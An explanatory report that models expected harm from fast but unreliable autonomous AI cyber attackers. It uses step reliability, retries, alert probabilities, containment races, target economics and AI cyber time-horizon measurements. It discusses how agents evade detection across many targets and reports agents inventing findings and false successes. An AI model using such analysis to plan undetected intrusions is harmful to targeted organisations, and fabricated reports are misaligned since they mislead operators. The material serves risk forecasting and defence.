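# Forecasting the harm from fast but unreliable autonomous cyber attackers

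## What a fast but unreliable attacker is, and how intrusions are measured

A cyber intrusion is an unauthorised entry into a computer network, usually to steal data, extort money or stop the owner's work. The supply of skilled people has long limited the number of serious intrusions, because a person had to decide what to try next. AI agents loosen that limit. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with software tools, choosing and carrying out its own actions, and one operator can run many copies cheaply and around the clock. Agents also make errors that a competent human intruder would rarely make, such as reporting a password that does not work or repeating a command that has already failed.

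An attacker that makes many attempts and many mistakes could do either more harm or less harm than one that makes few of each. A low success rate still produces many victims if the attacker tries enough networks, but each failed attempt may leave a trace for a defender to find. This became a practical question when Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described GTG-1002, a campaign in which AI agents attacked about 30 organisations, broke into a handful of them and sometimes invented their findings.

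### The stages of an intrusion

An intruder targeting a company with a few hundred computers begins with reconnaissance, which means finding out which machines face the internet, what software they run and who works at the company. The next step is initial access, in which the intruder gets into the network by exploiting a software flaw, logging in with a stolen password or tricking an employee. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the yearly review of intrusions investigated by Google's security firm Mandiant, reports that software flaws were the most common of these routes in 2025, at 32% of cases. Deception by telephone accounted for 11% and deception by email for 6%.

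The first machine an intruder compromises is seldom the one they want, so they use it to explore the network, collect more passwords and try to gain an administrator's rights. Moving from that machine to others in the same network is called lateral movement, and it often determines whether an intrusion is minor or severe. Finally, the intruder copies data out, or encrypts or destroys systems so that the company cannot work. Ransomware gangs, which demand payment to undo the damage, often do both.

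Most of the direct loss comes in those last stages, but attackers can still sell a half-finished intrusion. Some criminal groups specialise in gaining first access and hand it over to others who do the damage. Kutscher reported that 30% of ransomware operations in 2025 began with an earlier compromise, up from 15% a year before. An agent that can only gain first access could therefore still contribute to serious harm if someone more capable takes over.

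Researchers need a common list of steps to compare intrusions. The usual one is ATT&CK, which the American non-profit MITRE (2026) maintains and describes as a "knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques" drawn from real-world observation. A tactic is an aim, such as lateral movement, and a technique is a way of achieving it. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version for company networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, and the release added several techniques that rely on AI. Studies from before April 2026 count 14 tactics, because MITRE split "defense evasion" that month into hiding from the defences and impairing them.

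Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that an attacker may skip tactics on the list, use them in a different order or use the same one several times. This complicates step reliability, the probability that one attempt at one step of an intrusion works. An intruder who has found one way to move between machines can often reuse it, so the second move may be much easier than the first.

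### Five tiers of attacker

Attackers differ widely in money and skill. RAND (2024), the American research institute, ranked them by operational capacity on a five-level scale, OC1 to OC5, in a study of how to protect AI models from theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) kept the same definitions. The table gives rough upper limits on the people, time and money at each level. Its examples are simplified from the attack scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled.

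| Tier | People and time | Budget | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | An amateur emails a firm's accounts staff, posing as a manager who wants a payment made |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | A lone professional buys stolen passwords, copies customer records and threatens to publish them |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | A criminal gang encrypts a small company's files and demands a ransom |
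| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | A state-backed group crosses from a utility's office network into its control systems and disrupts the supply |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists ahead of the public state of the art, several years | $1 billion | A leading state steals defence secrets with malware that keeps changing its form |

The tiers classify operations, so the same group can appear at different levels. For example, a capable gang running a low-priority, untargeted attack counts as OC2. The tiers are thresholds on a continuum, and each includes the abilities of the tiers below it.

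A fast but unreliable agent fits this scale badly because the scale is built on the assumption that labour, skill and money rise together. An agent can supply the working hours of a large team on an OC1 budget and still lose track of a plan that one experienced person could easily follow. RAND's definition of OC1 partly covers this case, since it includes experienced hackers who launch completely untargeted "spray and pray" attacks. It then matters whether a very large number of OC1 attempts does harm comparable to that of a few OC3 operations. The capability scores in the RAND study are not enough to determine this, because they rate the chance that a single operation succeeds, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts.

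Uplift is how much AI improves an attacker's results over a stated baseline. Murray and colleagues divide it into efficacy uplift (each attack is more likely to work), volume uplift (attackers can launch more attacks) and target uplift (attackers can take on larger and better defended victims). An agent that makes many mistakes could provide a lot of volume uplift but very little efficacy or target uplift.

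### Clocks, speed and volume

Three measures of time recur in the evidence. Breakout time runs from the intruder's first foothold to the first lateral movement. Dwell time runs from the start of the intrusion to its detection. Containment time runs from detection until the intruder can do no further harm. If an intruder enters a network at 9:00 and reaches a second machine at 9:30, breakout time is 30 minutes. If the company notices a week later and needs two more days to shut the intruder out, dwell time is seven days and containment time is two, which gives the intruder nine days in total.

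The security company CrowdStrike (2026) put the average breakout time of criminal intruders at 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest at 27 seconds. Kutscher reported a median dwell time of 14 days across Mandiant's cases, and 122 days for espionage. The split between noticing an intruder and stopping one follows ordinary practice in the field. Portland State University's *Incident Response* summarises guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, that treated detection and analysis as one phase and containment, eradication and recovery as another.

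These numbers are easy to misuse. IBM's yearly survey of breached organisations, as reported in SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), found that victims took 183 days on average to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it. The 183 days is 13 times Mandiant's median of 14, but the two figures are not directly comparable. IBM reports a mean, which a few very long cases affect far more than they affect a median, and the two samples contain different victims. Dwell time also depends as much on the intruder as on the defender. Google Cloud (2026) attributed the rise in Mandiant's median, from 11 days to 14, largely to intruders who hid in network devices that standard monitoring does not cover.

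A faster attacker takes less time per intrusion. Attack volume is the number of separate intrusion attempts launched in a given period, across all targets. People often confuse the two when they call an AI attacker "fast", but either can change without the other. In 2022, the median time between a first intruder's entry and the hand-over to a second criminal group was more than eight hours, and by 2025 it was 22 seconds. Kutscher attributes the drop to the first group increasingly installing the second group's tools during the original break-in. This is a large gain in speed, but it doesn't necessarily add victims. CrowdStrike (2026) also reports an 89% rise in a year in the activity of attackers who use AI, which is closer to growth in volume. That figure doesn't cleanly measure what AI added, because some of those attackers might have become busier anyway or might have started using AI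 only that year.

Speed and volume help an attacker in different ways. Speed can make up for being easy to detect, because an intruder who finishes before a defender can respond has little reason to fear detection. Volume produces victims even when each intrusion is slow, but it also gives defenders more examples to learn from, and a security company that recognises an attack on one customer can block it for the rest. Neither is the same as the amount of traffic an agent generates inside a single network. An agent that sends thousands of requests to one company has launched one intrusion attempt, which may not even be quick if most of those requests are retries.

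### Three kinds of unreliability

An attacker can be unreliable in at least three ways: it can fail at a step, believe a false result, or abandon or forget its plan. The last two are failures of coherence, which is how well an attacker keeps a correct picture of its situation and follows one plan over many steps.

The simplest kind of unreliability is failing at a step. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistant to Agent*, tested three AI systems for penetration testing, the practice of attacking a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Each of 20 tasks named a publicly known flaw and asked the system to exploit it. The researchers ran each system on every task three times with each of two underlying models, and checked all 360 runs by hand. Only 69 succeeded. In 81% of the 291 failures, the system recognised the flaw at some point but could not build a working attack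 on it. Better tools can reduce such failures. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, gave one system the tool instructions it lacked, and its completion rate on a set of web tasks rose from 27% to 38%.

Failure at a step may reduce harm by less than the raw success rate suggests. If attempts take few resources, the agent can try again or move on to the next company, and the number of attempts makes up for the lower success rate. But the failures make the agent easier to detect, since monitoring software tends to record rejected logins and malformed requests.

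Accepting a false result is a different problem, and more attempts do not fix it. The systems that Yu and colleagues tested reported 132 successes, nearly twice the true number. In one run, the target returned an error message and the system carried on as though its command had worked. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) describes a system that declared a stage complete after only working out how to do it. Later, in long tasks, the same system began to treat genuine results as doubtful.

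The effect on harm depends on what the agent does next. If it wrongly concludes that it has finished, it stops, and the victim loses nothing. If it tries an imaginary password across a network, it causes a string of failed logins and gains nothing. Either way, the operator has to sort through the agent's claims, which increase with the number of targets. At the rate Yu and colleagues found, someone would have to check almost two reported successes for every real one. Software can do some of this checking, such as testing whether a password opens an account, but judging whether a stolen document is valuable is harder to automate.

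Losing track of the plan matters most in long intrusions. Deng and colleagues examined 200 failed runs and attributed 58% to poor planning or lost information, and 42% to missing tools, missing knowledge and incorrectly executed commands. Some agents forgot credentials they had found, while others committed too soon to one line of attack or kept exploring without ever attacking. Better tools eliminated 68% of failures on tasks of one to three steps, but 79% of failures remained on a simulated company network that required five to ten steps across several machines.

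Forgetting may be the smaller part of the problem. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) gave two systems a running record of what they had examined, and neither did better. In the stalled runs the researchers could review, all from the older system, the agent already had evidence of a way forward but never turned it into a plan.

An attacker with this fault can break into a network and then fail to reach the machines where the large losses occur, which limits the harm. The fault probably also makes the attacker easier to detect, because mapping the same network over and over produces repetitive traffic and prolongs the intrusion. The exception is an agent that abandons the intrusion but leaves a working back door. An unused back door produces very little activity to detect, and someone else may use it.

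These faults can occur together. Three quarters of the runs that Yu and colleagues labelled as drifting off the path also repeated mistakes. The percentages are quickly going out of date, though the distinctions between the faults should last longer. The two models in that test, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, date from 2025. Lovelace and colleagues found that a newer autonomous system running Claude Opus 4.8 completed all three of their practice targets, including two that the older system never finished. However, published solutions to those targets may have been in the training data.

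### What each kind of evidence can show

Laboratory trials show what an agent does at each step and why it fails, but Deng and colleagues caution that contest-style targets always have a solution, whereas a real system may have no exploitable flaw. Records of human intruders and of worms, programs that spread by themselves, show how much damage crude high-volume attacks and careful low-volume ones have done, but none of those attacks involved an AI agent. Incident data such as Mandiant's, which rest on more than 500,000 hours of investigation in 2025, describe real networks and real response times. Accounts of intrusions run by AI are the most direct evidence, but there are few of them, and an AI developer sees only the use of its own models. Expert estimates can cover situations that nobody has yet observed, but they are judgements, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions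 on the exact numbers in theirs. All the records of real attacks are biased because they contain only the intrusions somebody noticed. RAND warns that publicly known attacks are a subset of the real ones, especially for the most advanced operations. The missing cases are disproportionately those of quiet, careful intruders, with whom a noisy agent has to be compared, so the records probably understate the harm such intruders do.

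## A model of volume, reliability and detection

A noisy agent and a quiet intruder can be compared on one scale, expected harm, which is the average loss over a year in dollars. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build it from four numbers:

expected harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose 50 criminal groups each attack 200 companies a year, 1% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The groups make 10,000 attempts, breach 100 companies and cause $10 million of harm. (The figures are illustrative, as are most of those below. Real success rates and response times vary widely.)

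Murray, Barrett and colleagues count actors and attempts separately because AI can draw in new attackers as well as speed up existing ones. The terms multiply, so doubling the number of attempts offsets halving the success rate. When an agent lets each group make ten times as many attempts, expected harm doubles if the attempts succeed a fifth as often and halves if they succeed a twentieth as often.

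The last term has to be the average loss among companies that attackers breach, which can be far below the average loss among companies they try to breach. For example, an unreliable agent might attack 90 small firms that would each lose $20,000 and have a 5% chance of a breach, and 10 large firms that would each lose $2 million and have a 0.5% chance. It will mostly breach the small firms, and the expected loss is $190,000. Multiplying the average chance by the average loss across all 100 firms gives about $990,000, which is too high because the firms with the most to lose are the hardest to breach.

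### Completing a chain of steps

The success term takes the most work to model. Let p be step reliability, the probability that one try at a step succeeds. If an intrusion has n independent steps and the attacker gets one try at each, the intrusion succeeds with probability p^n.

A realistic value for n is 32. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which the UK AI Security Institute scores on 32 steps. An attacker completes all 32 with probability 19% at p = 0.95 and 72% at p = 0.99. Cutting the failure rate per step from 5% to 1% therefore almost quadruples the success rate, so small gains in reliability can matter a lot in long intrusions.

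Murray and colleagues likewise multiply the chances of success when every step is necessary. When any one of several methods would be enough for a step, the step fails only if all of them fail, so two independent methods that each work half the time give a 75% chance of success. An agent that knows many methods can therefore have high step reliability even if each method is poor. Murray and colleagues also treat each step as all or nothing, so an attacker who copies half the files counts as having failed.

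Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a continuous version of p^n, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. The probability of success then decays exponentially with the length of the task, and the agent's 50% time horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so a 50% chance becomes 25%. The 80% time horizon is about a third of the 50% one. The model roughly fit data on software tasks, which Ord took as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

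### Retries and alerts

Intruders usually get more than one try, but each failure may alert the defender.

Let d be the probability that a failed try raises an alert. The agent can complete a step unnoticed by succeeding at once, with probability p. It can also fail quietly and then succeed, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d)p, or fail quietly twice and then succeed, and so on. These terms form a geometric series, and they add up to p / (p + (1 − p)d). For n steps in a row, the chance of finishing with no alert is

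(p / (p + (1 − p)d))^n

With n = 32 and d = 0.1, an agent with p = 0.9 finishes unnoticed 70% of the time, compared with 3% if it had only one try per step. At p = 0.5 it finishes unnoticed only 5% of the time, but with single tries the chance would be about one in four billion. Retries therefore greatly improve an unreliable attacker's chances, provided that most failures go unnoticed.

The result depends on the average number of alerts per step, d(1 − p)/p. At p = 0.5 the agent averages 32 failures and 3.2 alerts over the whole chain. At p = 0.9 it averages fewer than four failures and about 0.36 alerts. Reducing the number of failures has the same effect as reducing, by the same factor, the chance that each one raises an alert, so the less reliable agent would match the more reliable one's 70% if each of its failures were one-ninth as likely to raise an alert.

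Successful steps can raise alerts too. If each one has a 1% chance of doing so, the 70% drops to 51%.

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) contains the closest published model. One of its examples has 100,000 attackers, each facing 15 layers of defence. An attacker needs 20 tries on average to break a layer, and each failed try has a 5% chance of detection. Lohn puts the probability that any attacker gets through undetected at under 5%.

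That figure comes from putting the average number of failed tries, 285 per attacker, into the formula. But a few attackers get lucky and need far fewer tries, and they account for almost all the successes. Averaging over all possible numbers of failed tries, as the geometric series does, gives about 4.5 successful attackers and a 99% chance of at least one.

Lohn's main conclusion still holds after the correction. A modest number of extra layers offsets an enormous increase in attackers, and 22 layers instead of 15 would bring the risk back under 5%. But the correction changes which defence is the better choice. Doubling the layers and doubling the detection rate are equally good in Lohn's version. In the exact version, doubling the layers cuts the risk to about 0.02%, compared with about 1% for doubling the detection rate, because the luckiest attackers make few failed attempts that could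 be detected.

### The race after an alert

After an alert, someone still has to read it, believe it and shut the intruder out. Let R be the mean time this takes, in hours, and assume the actual time is exponentially distributed, so that containment is equally likely in any hour, given that it has not happened yet. An attacker who needs T more hours when the alert is raised then finishes before being contained with probability e^(−T/R).

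With R = 10 hours, an attacker who needs one more hour wins the race 90% of the time, and one who needs 24 more hours wins 9% of the time.

The next table combines this with the chance of never raising an alert, for 32 steps and d = 0.1. It assumes the worst case for the attacker, in which any alert comes at the start.

| Step reliability | No alert at all | Succeeds, 1-hour intrusion | Succeeds, 24-hour intrusion |
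|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70% | 97% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 91% | 13% |

An agent that fails half its tries but finishes in an hour does better than one that fails a tenth of them and takes a day. This is the clearest case in which speed makes up for noise. The comparison somewhat favors the unreliable agent, which will tend to be slower because it needs 64 tries on average to get through 32 steps, against 36 for the other. The table also leaves out every alert after the first, although several alerts from one network would probably get a faster response than one.

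The average containment time can be misleading because response times vary between companies. Suppose half of all companies contain intruders in one hour on average and the other half in 19 hours. The overall mean is still 10 hours, but an attacker who needs one hour now finishes before containment 66% of the time instead of 90%, and one who needs 24 hours does so 14% of the time instead of 9%. Slow attackers succeed mainly at badly defended companies, so their success depends more on the worst response times than on typical ones.

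An agent can save only so much time. Lohn points out that it still has to wait for a person to open a deceptive email, that files leave a network only as fast as the connection allows, and that a disk encrypts at the same speed whoever gives the command. Defenders can also slow an attack by requiring human approval for risky actions or locking accounts after failed logins.

*Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) describes a different kind of race, in which the defender finds and repairs broken layers while the attacker breaks new ones. The attacker never gets through if the number of layers exceeds the ratio of the defender's time per layer to the attacker's. If the defender takes ten hours per layer and the attacker takes one, the defender needs more than ten layers. If an attacking agent cuts that one hour to six minutes, the defender needs more than 100 layers, which few companies could build.

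### From one target to many

If an attacker targets 100 companies and each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, it will breach five companies on average. The probability of at least one breach is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. With 59 targets, that probability is still 95%.

An attacker who needs just one victim, whoever it is, is nearly certain to succeed. But total harm depends on the average number of breaches, which grows only in proportion to the number of targets.

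Independence is a strong assumption. Lohn (2026) observes that copies of today's worms and botnets typically all fail or all succeed against a given target, because every copy tries the same thing. Suppose the 100 companies use ten different software set-ups, with ten companies on each, and an attack on a set-up works at either all ten or none. The average is still five breaches, but the chance of at least one breach falls from 99.4% to 40%. If all 100 companies share one set-up, that chance falls to 5%, but a successful attack breaches every company. Correlation doesn't change the expected harm, but it makes quiet years more common and concentrates the harm in a few very bad ones.

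A single company facing many attackers is better off when those attackers are similar. In Lohn's 2019 model, similarity between attackers reduces the defences needed by more than similarity between defences increases them. AI could make attackers more or less similar. Agents can vary their approach in ways a worm cannot, but thousands of attackers running the same few models may miss the same weaknesses.

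Targets can also warn each other. Herley (2016) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that mass attacks are especially vulnerable to such warnings, because an attack that reaches millions of people is hard to miss and prompts defenders to respond. Lohn's 2026 model leaves this effect out, though Lohn acknowledges that patching a flaw after one attack would stop every other attacker who relied on it.

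Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success and a 1% chance of exposing the whole campaign. If the attacker works through a list and the first exposure protects everyone further down, the expected number of breaches levels off at five, however long the list is. An attacker who needs every intrusion to stay hidden until a common moment, for example to encrypt all the victims' files on the same night, is worse off, because a single exposure at any target ruins the plan.

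| Targets attacked | Breaches with no warnings | Breaches if an exposure protects the remaining targets | Breaches if an exposure ruins the whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 500 | 25.0 | 5.0 | 0.2 |

In the last column, increasing the number of targets from 100 to 500 cuts the harm by about 90%. Harm is greatest at about 100 targets, which is one divided by the chance of exposure. A patient criminal group with a valuable secret flaw would therefore do better to use it sparingly, and could waste it by giving it to a noisy agent.

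Warnings have to reach companies before the attack does. If an agent attacks 50 companies an hour and a warning takes ten hours to arrive and take effect, the agent attacks another 500 companies in the meantime. If an attacker can hit every company at once, the first column of the table applies instead of the middle one.

Vulnerable targets can also run out. A 5% success rate might mean that every attempt has a 5% chance of breaching any given company, or that five companies in 100 can be breached every time and the rest are safe. A second round of attacks on the same companies would breach almost as many new ones as the first if all are equally vulnerable, but none if only those five are.

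Suppose 50 of 1,000 companies are open to attack, and agents pick targets at random without recording which ones they have tried. The first 1,000 attempts breach about 32 companies, the next 1,000 add 12 and the next add four. This decline follows the random-search curve from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden objects. One agent working through a complete list of the companies would find all 50 in the first 1,000 attempts. Separate criminal groups don't share such a list, and Herley noted in a talk that independent attackers end up attacking the same victims, which lowers the return for each attacker.

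More volume therefore raises harm when attempts take few resources and vary, vulnerable targets remain, and each intrusion does its damage before defenders are warned. It adds little once the targets run out or defenders have shared what they know. It lowers harm when the extra attempts expose a method that would have done more damage if attackers had used it more carefully.

A flood of alerts could help the attacker, because defenders have limited time to read them and might respond to each more slowly. If mean containment time rose from 10 hours to 20, an attacker who needs 24 more hours would finish before containment 30% of the time instead of 9%. But AI may also help defenders investigate more alerts, as Lohn (2026) notes, so the net effect is uncertain.

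### Results that an attacker can check

All of this assumes that the agent knows when a step has failed. Volume makes up for errors only when someone can separate real successes from false ones with little effort.

Suppose an agent reports 1,000 stolen passwords, of which 20 work. Software that tests one password per second finds the 20 in about 17 minutes, so the 980 errors hardly matter. Now suppose the agent reports 1,000 documents as valuable, of which 20 are, and a person needs 15 minutes to judge each one. Sorting them takes 250 hours. The error rate is the same in both cases, but in the second, an attacker who used the agent to make up for a shortage of hackers is now short of analysts.

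Answers can also be checked during a run. McFadyen and colleagues gave models up to 999 submissions per attempt and told them either whether each answer was correct or only that it had been saved. Repeated submissions improved results on all five benchmarks they compared, which covered software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Feedback on correctness helped most where it could guide further search. A password prompt gives an intruder this kind of feedback by accepting or rejecting each guess. An earlier study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that software agents struggled without clear feedback loops.

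An agent cannot retry a failed step if it doesn't notice the failure. Let e be the chance that the agent wrongly believes it has completed a step and builds the rest of its plan on that belief. The chance of getting through all n steps without such an error is (1 − e)^n, which is 52% for e = 2% and n = 32. Multiplying this by the earlier 70% gives the reliable agent a 37% chance of finishing undetected.

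Testing a password against a live system requires a login attempt, which can raise an alert. Even if each rejected login had only a 0.1% chance of raising one, an agent that tried 980 wrong passwords on one network would go unnoticed only 38% of the time. If the agent spread these attempts over hundreds of companies, each would see only a few failures, which may look like typing errors. Being able to check results therefore helps an attacker who targets many companies more than one who concentrates on a single network.

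Stealthy operations gain much less from volume. A spy who needs to stay in one ministry's network for months cannot finish within a containment time of ten hours, so success depends on not raising an alert that somebody acts on. A 1% chance of such an alert each day leaves a 30% chance of lasting 120 days. Sending more agents into the same ministry increases the daily risk. Sending them to other ministries helps only if the spy doesn't mind which ministry is breached.

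Extra attempts may also do little to help with long operations. McFadyen and colleagues compared spending a fixed budget on one long attempt with splitting it among several shorter ones, and splitting helped least on tasks where the agent's actions keep changing its environment. An intrusion is this kind of task. If ten agents each get a third of the way into a network, their progress doesn't add up to a complete intrusion unless they can pass on what they found.

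Some steps allow only one try. An agent that crashes the machine it came in through may lose its access for good, and one that sends a ransom demand before copying the data has revealed its presence and gained little. If an operation contains five such steps, an agent with p = 0.5 completes all of them 3% of the time, and an agent with p = 0.9 does so 59% of the time. Sabotage of industrial equipment probably involves such steps, since a mistaken command can trip a safety system and alert the operators before any damage occurs.

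### The economics of mass and targeted attacks

Whether anyone launches all these attempts depends on money. According to Herley, a criminal who wants profit needs the average gain per attack to exceed the average cost, counting the attacks that fail. He separates scalable attacks, such as spam, from non-scalable ones, which include any that require research on each victim. Doubling the number of people attacked barely raises the total cost of a scalable attack, whereas the cost of a non-scalable attack rises in proportion.

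Agents blur this distinction. They research and make decisions about each target, so the total cost still grows with the number of targets, but the cost per target is low. Suppose a human team spends $5,000 per company and succeeds 20% of the time. Each success costs it $25,000, so it has to ignore any company worth less than that. An agent that costs $50 per company and succeeds 1% of the time spends $5,000 per success, which makes many more companies worth attacking even though the agent is 20 times less reliable.

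*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that attackers who put effort into each victim need victims of well above average value, and must be able to identify them. By its figures, wealth is so concentrated that fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average. Everyone else is a poor target for such attacks, which helps explain why so many careless users come to no harm. They would lose some of this protection if the effort needed per victim fell far enough.

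Cheap attempts also make it easier to choose targets. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) gives the example of a population in which one person in 10,000 would be a profitable victim and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off. The attacker must then find a visible trait that is 500 times more common among profitable victims than among the rest. Few tests are that good. By Herley's figures, the ratio for mammograms is about 14.5. If attempts become so cheap that one success in 2,000 is enough, the trait needs to be only five times more common, and rough guesses from a company's size or industry might do. The paper uses the same reasoning to show that the share of victims worth attacking falls sharply as victims become rarer.

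An attacker who gets into an account may still make no money from it. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need accomplices, often unwitting, to turn stolen money into cash. Herley identifies the supply of those accomplices as the limit on password theft. He also cites a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million. If an agent steals 100 times as many passwords but the number of accomplices stays the same, the thieves' income will not grow 100-fold.

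The profit condition is a reasonable guide to how many criminals will use agents, but a poor guide to how much damage they will do. A company has to investigate and rebuild its systems even if the attacker earns nothing. Ransomware has also made it easier to turn access into money, because the victim pays the attacker. And attackers who want secrets or disruption don't need to make money from their access.

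### The weakest assumptions

The assumption most likely to be badly wrong is that retries are independent. At the opposite extreme, p = 0.5 means that half of the steps always work for a given agent and the other half never do. Retrying then does not help, and the chance of completing 32 steps falls from 5% back to one in four billion.

Repeated attempts at the same task are neither independent nor certain to have the same outcome, and there is evidence that they are some distance from independence. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed repeated runs of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. If runs were independent and tasks of the same length were equally hard, every run should have succeeded or every run should have failed in about 60% of the sets of repeated runs. The actual figure was 83%. Part of the gap reflects tasks that are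 unusually easy or hard for their length, but whatever the cause, an attacker stuck at a hard step will often do better by trying another company than by trying the same one again.

The assumption that step reliability is constant is also doubtful. In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found that a falling rate fitted every AI model better. The difference is large for long intrusions. On a task eight times as long as its 50% time horizon, an agent with a constant failure rate succeeds 0.4% of the time. With the falling rate Hamilton estimated for AI agents, it succeeds about 9% of the time.

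It isn't clear what that fall means. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves of this kind cannot show whether agents become more reliable as they work or the tasks are a mixture of easy and hard ones. In Zhao's experiments, agents did worse at the same steps when those steps belonged to a longer task. One small model got the first 24 steps of an arithmetic problem right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to 48 steps. The main cause appeared to be the longer input. Arithmetic is very different from hacking, and stronger models may cope better, but an intruding agent also accumulates a long record of its actions, so p may well fall as n rises.

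If the explanation is instead that targets differ in difficulty, an attacker with many targets benefits. Suppose p is 0.99 on half of all networks and 0.91 on the other half. Applying the earlier formula to the average, 0.95, gives a 19% chance of completing 32 steps. The actual average success rate is 39%, nearly all of it from the easy half. An agent's average performance can therefore understate what it would achieve against thousands of networks, some of which will be very easy.

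The alert probability d is unlikely to stay fixed either. Twenty failed logins in a minute are much more suspicious than one, so d probably rises as an agent repeats itself. This hurts a forgetful agent more than the formula suggests, because its failures come in clusters. A version of the model with correlated retries and a rising d would favour attackers who try each network briefly and move on. The low cost of attempts would also encourage this approach.

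## Tests of how long AI agents stay on course

Laboratory tests can measure part of that model, namely how often agents succeed and how their success rate changes as the work gets longer. Researchers either give an agent many separate tasks of different lengths and see at what length success drops off, or put it in a cyber range, a simulated company network, and measure how far it gets. Agents have improved so quickly on both kinds of test that the tests keep running out of difficult problems.

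### Measuring a cyber time horizon

A time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explained its version in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). Each task asks the model to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then used each model's successes and failures to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

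METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons mainly on software tasks, uses a similar method with six runs per task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, H is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If H is one hour and b is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

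The time horizon describes how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent spends working. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour time horizon might take 30 minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

The result also depends on how much computing the testers allow. AISI stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, though a real attacker could continue for as long as they could pay. The limit keeps old and new models comparable, but AISI says it understates what the newer ones can do. In its cyber ranges, the institute allows up to 100 million tokens and expects performance to keep improving beyond that. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, also concluded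 that evaluators need to allow many tokens to see what recent models can do.

### How fast the horizon has grown

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time at 80% reliability was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one.

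Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. The 4.7-month figure therefore describes progress up to February 2026, and the same tasks cannot give a precise figure for later models. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI said in December that it had repeatedly raised its forecasts during the year and saw no evidence of the acceleration slowing.

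The February estimate does not depend much on the choice of models, since leaving out any single one gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Software tasks give a similar figure. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon for software had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. METR (2026) put the doubling time of its 50% horizon at about 131 days since 2023, compared with 196 days over its whole series, which starts with models from 2019.

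METR's tests have reached the same limit. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes. When it added an early version of Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Estimates near that limit are also fragile. In March, correcting a modelling mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones (METR, 2026).

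### From a coin flip to near certainty

A 50% time horizon tells an attacker little about an operation that has to work the first time. The constant-failure-rate model that Ord proposed, in which this horizon is a half-life, offered a simple way to convert it into a horizon for a higher success rate:

probability of success = 2^(−t/H)

The 80% horizon is then about a third of the 50% horizon, as before, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it (0.0145H). A model that completes ten-hour tasks half the time would complete tasks of just over three hours 80% of the time, and tasks of just under nine minutes 99% of the time.

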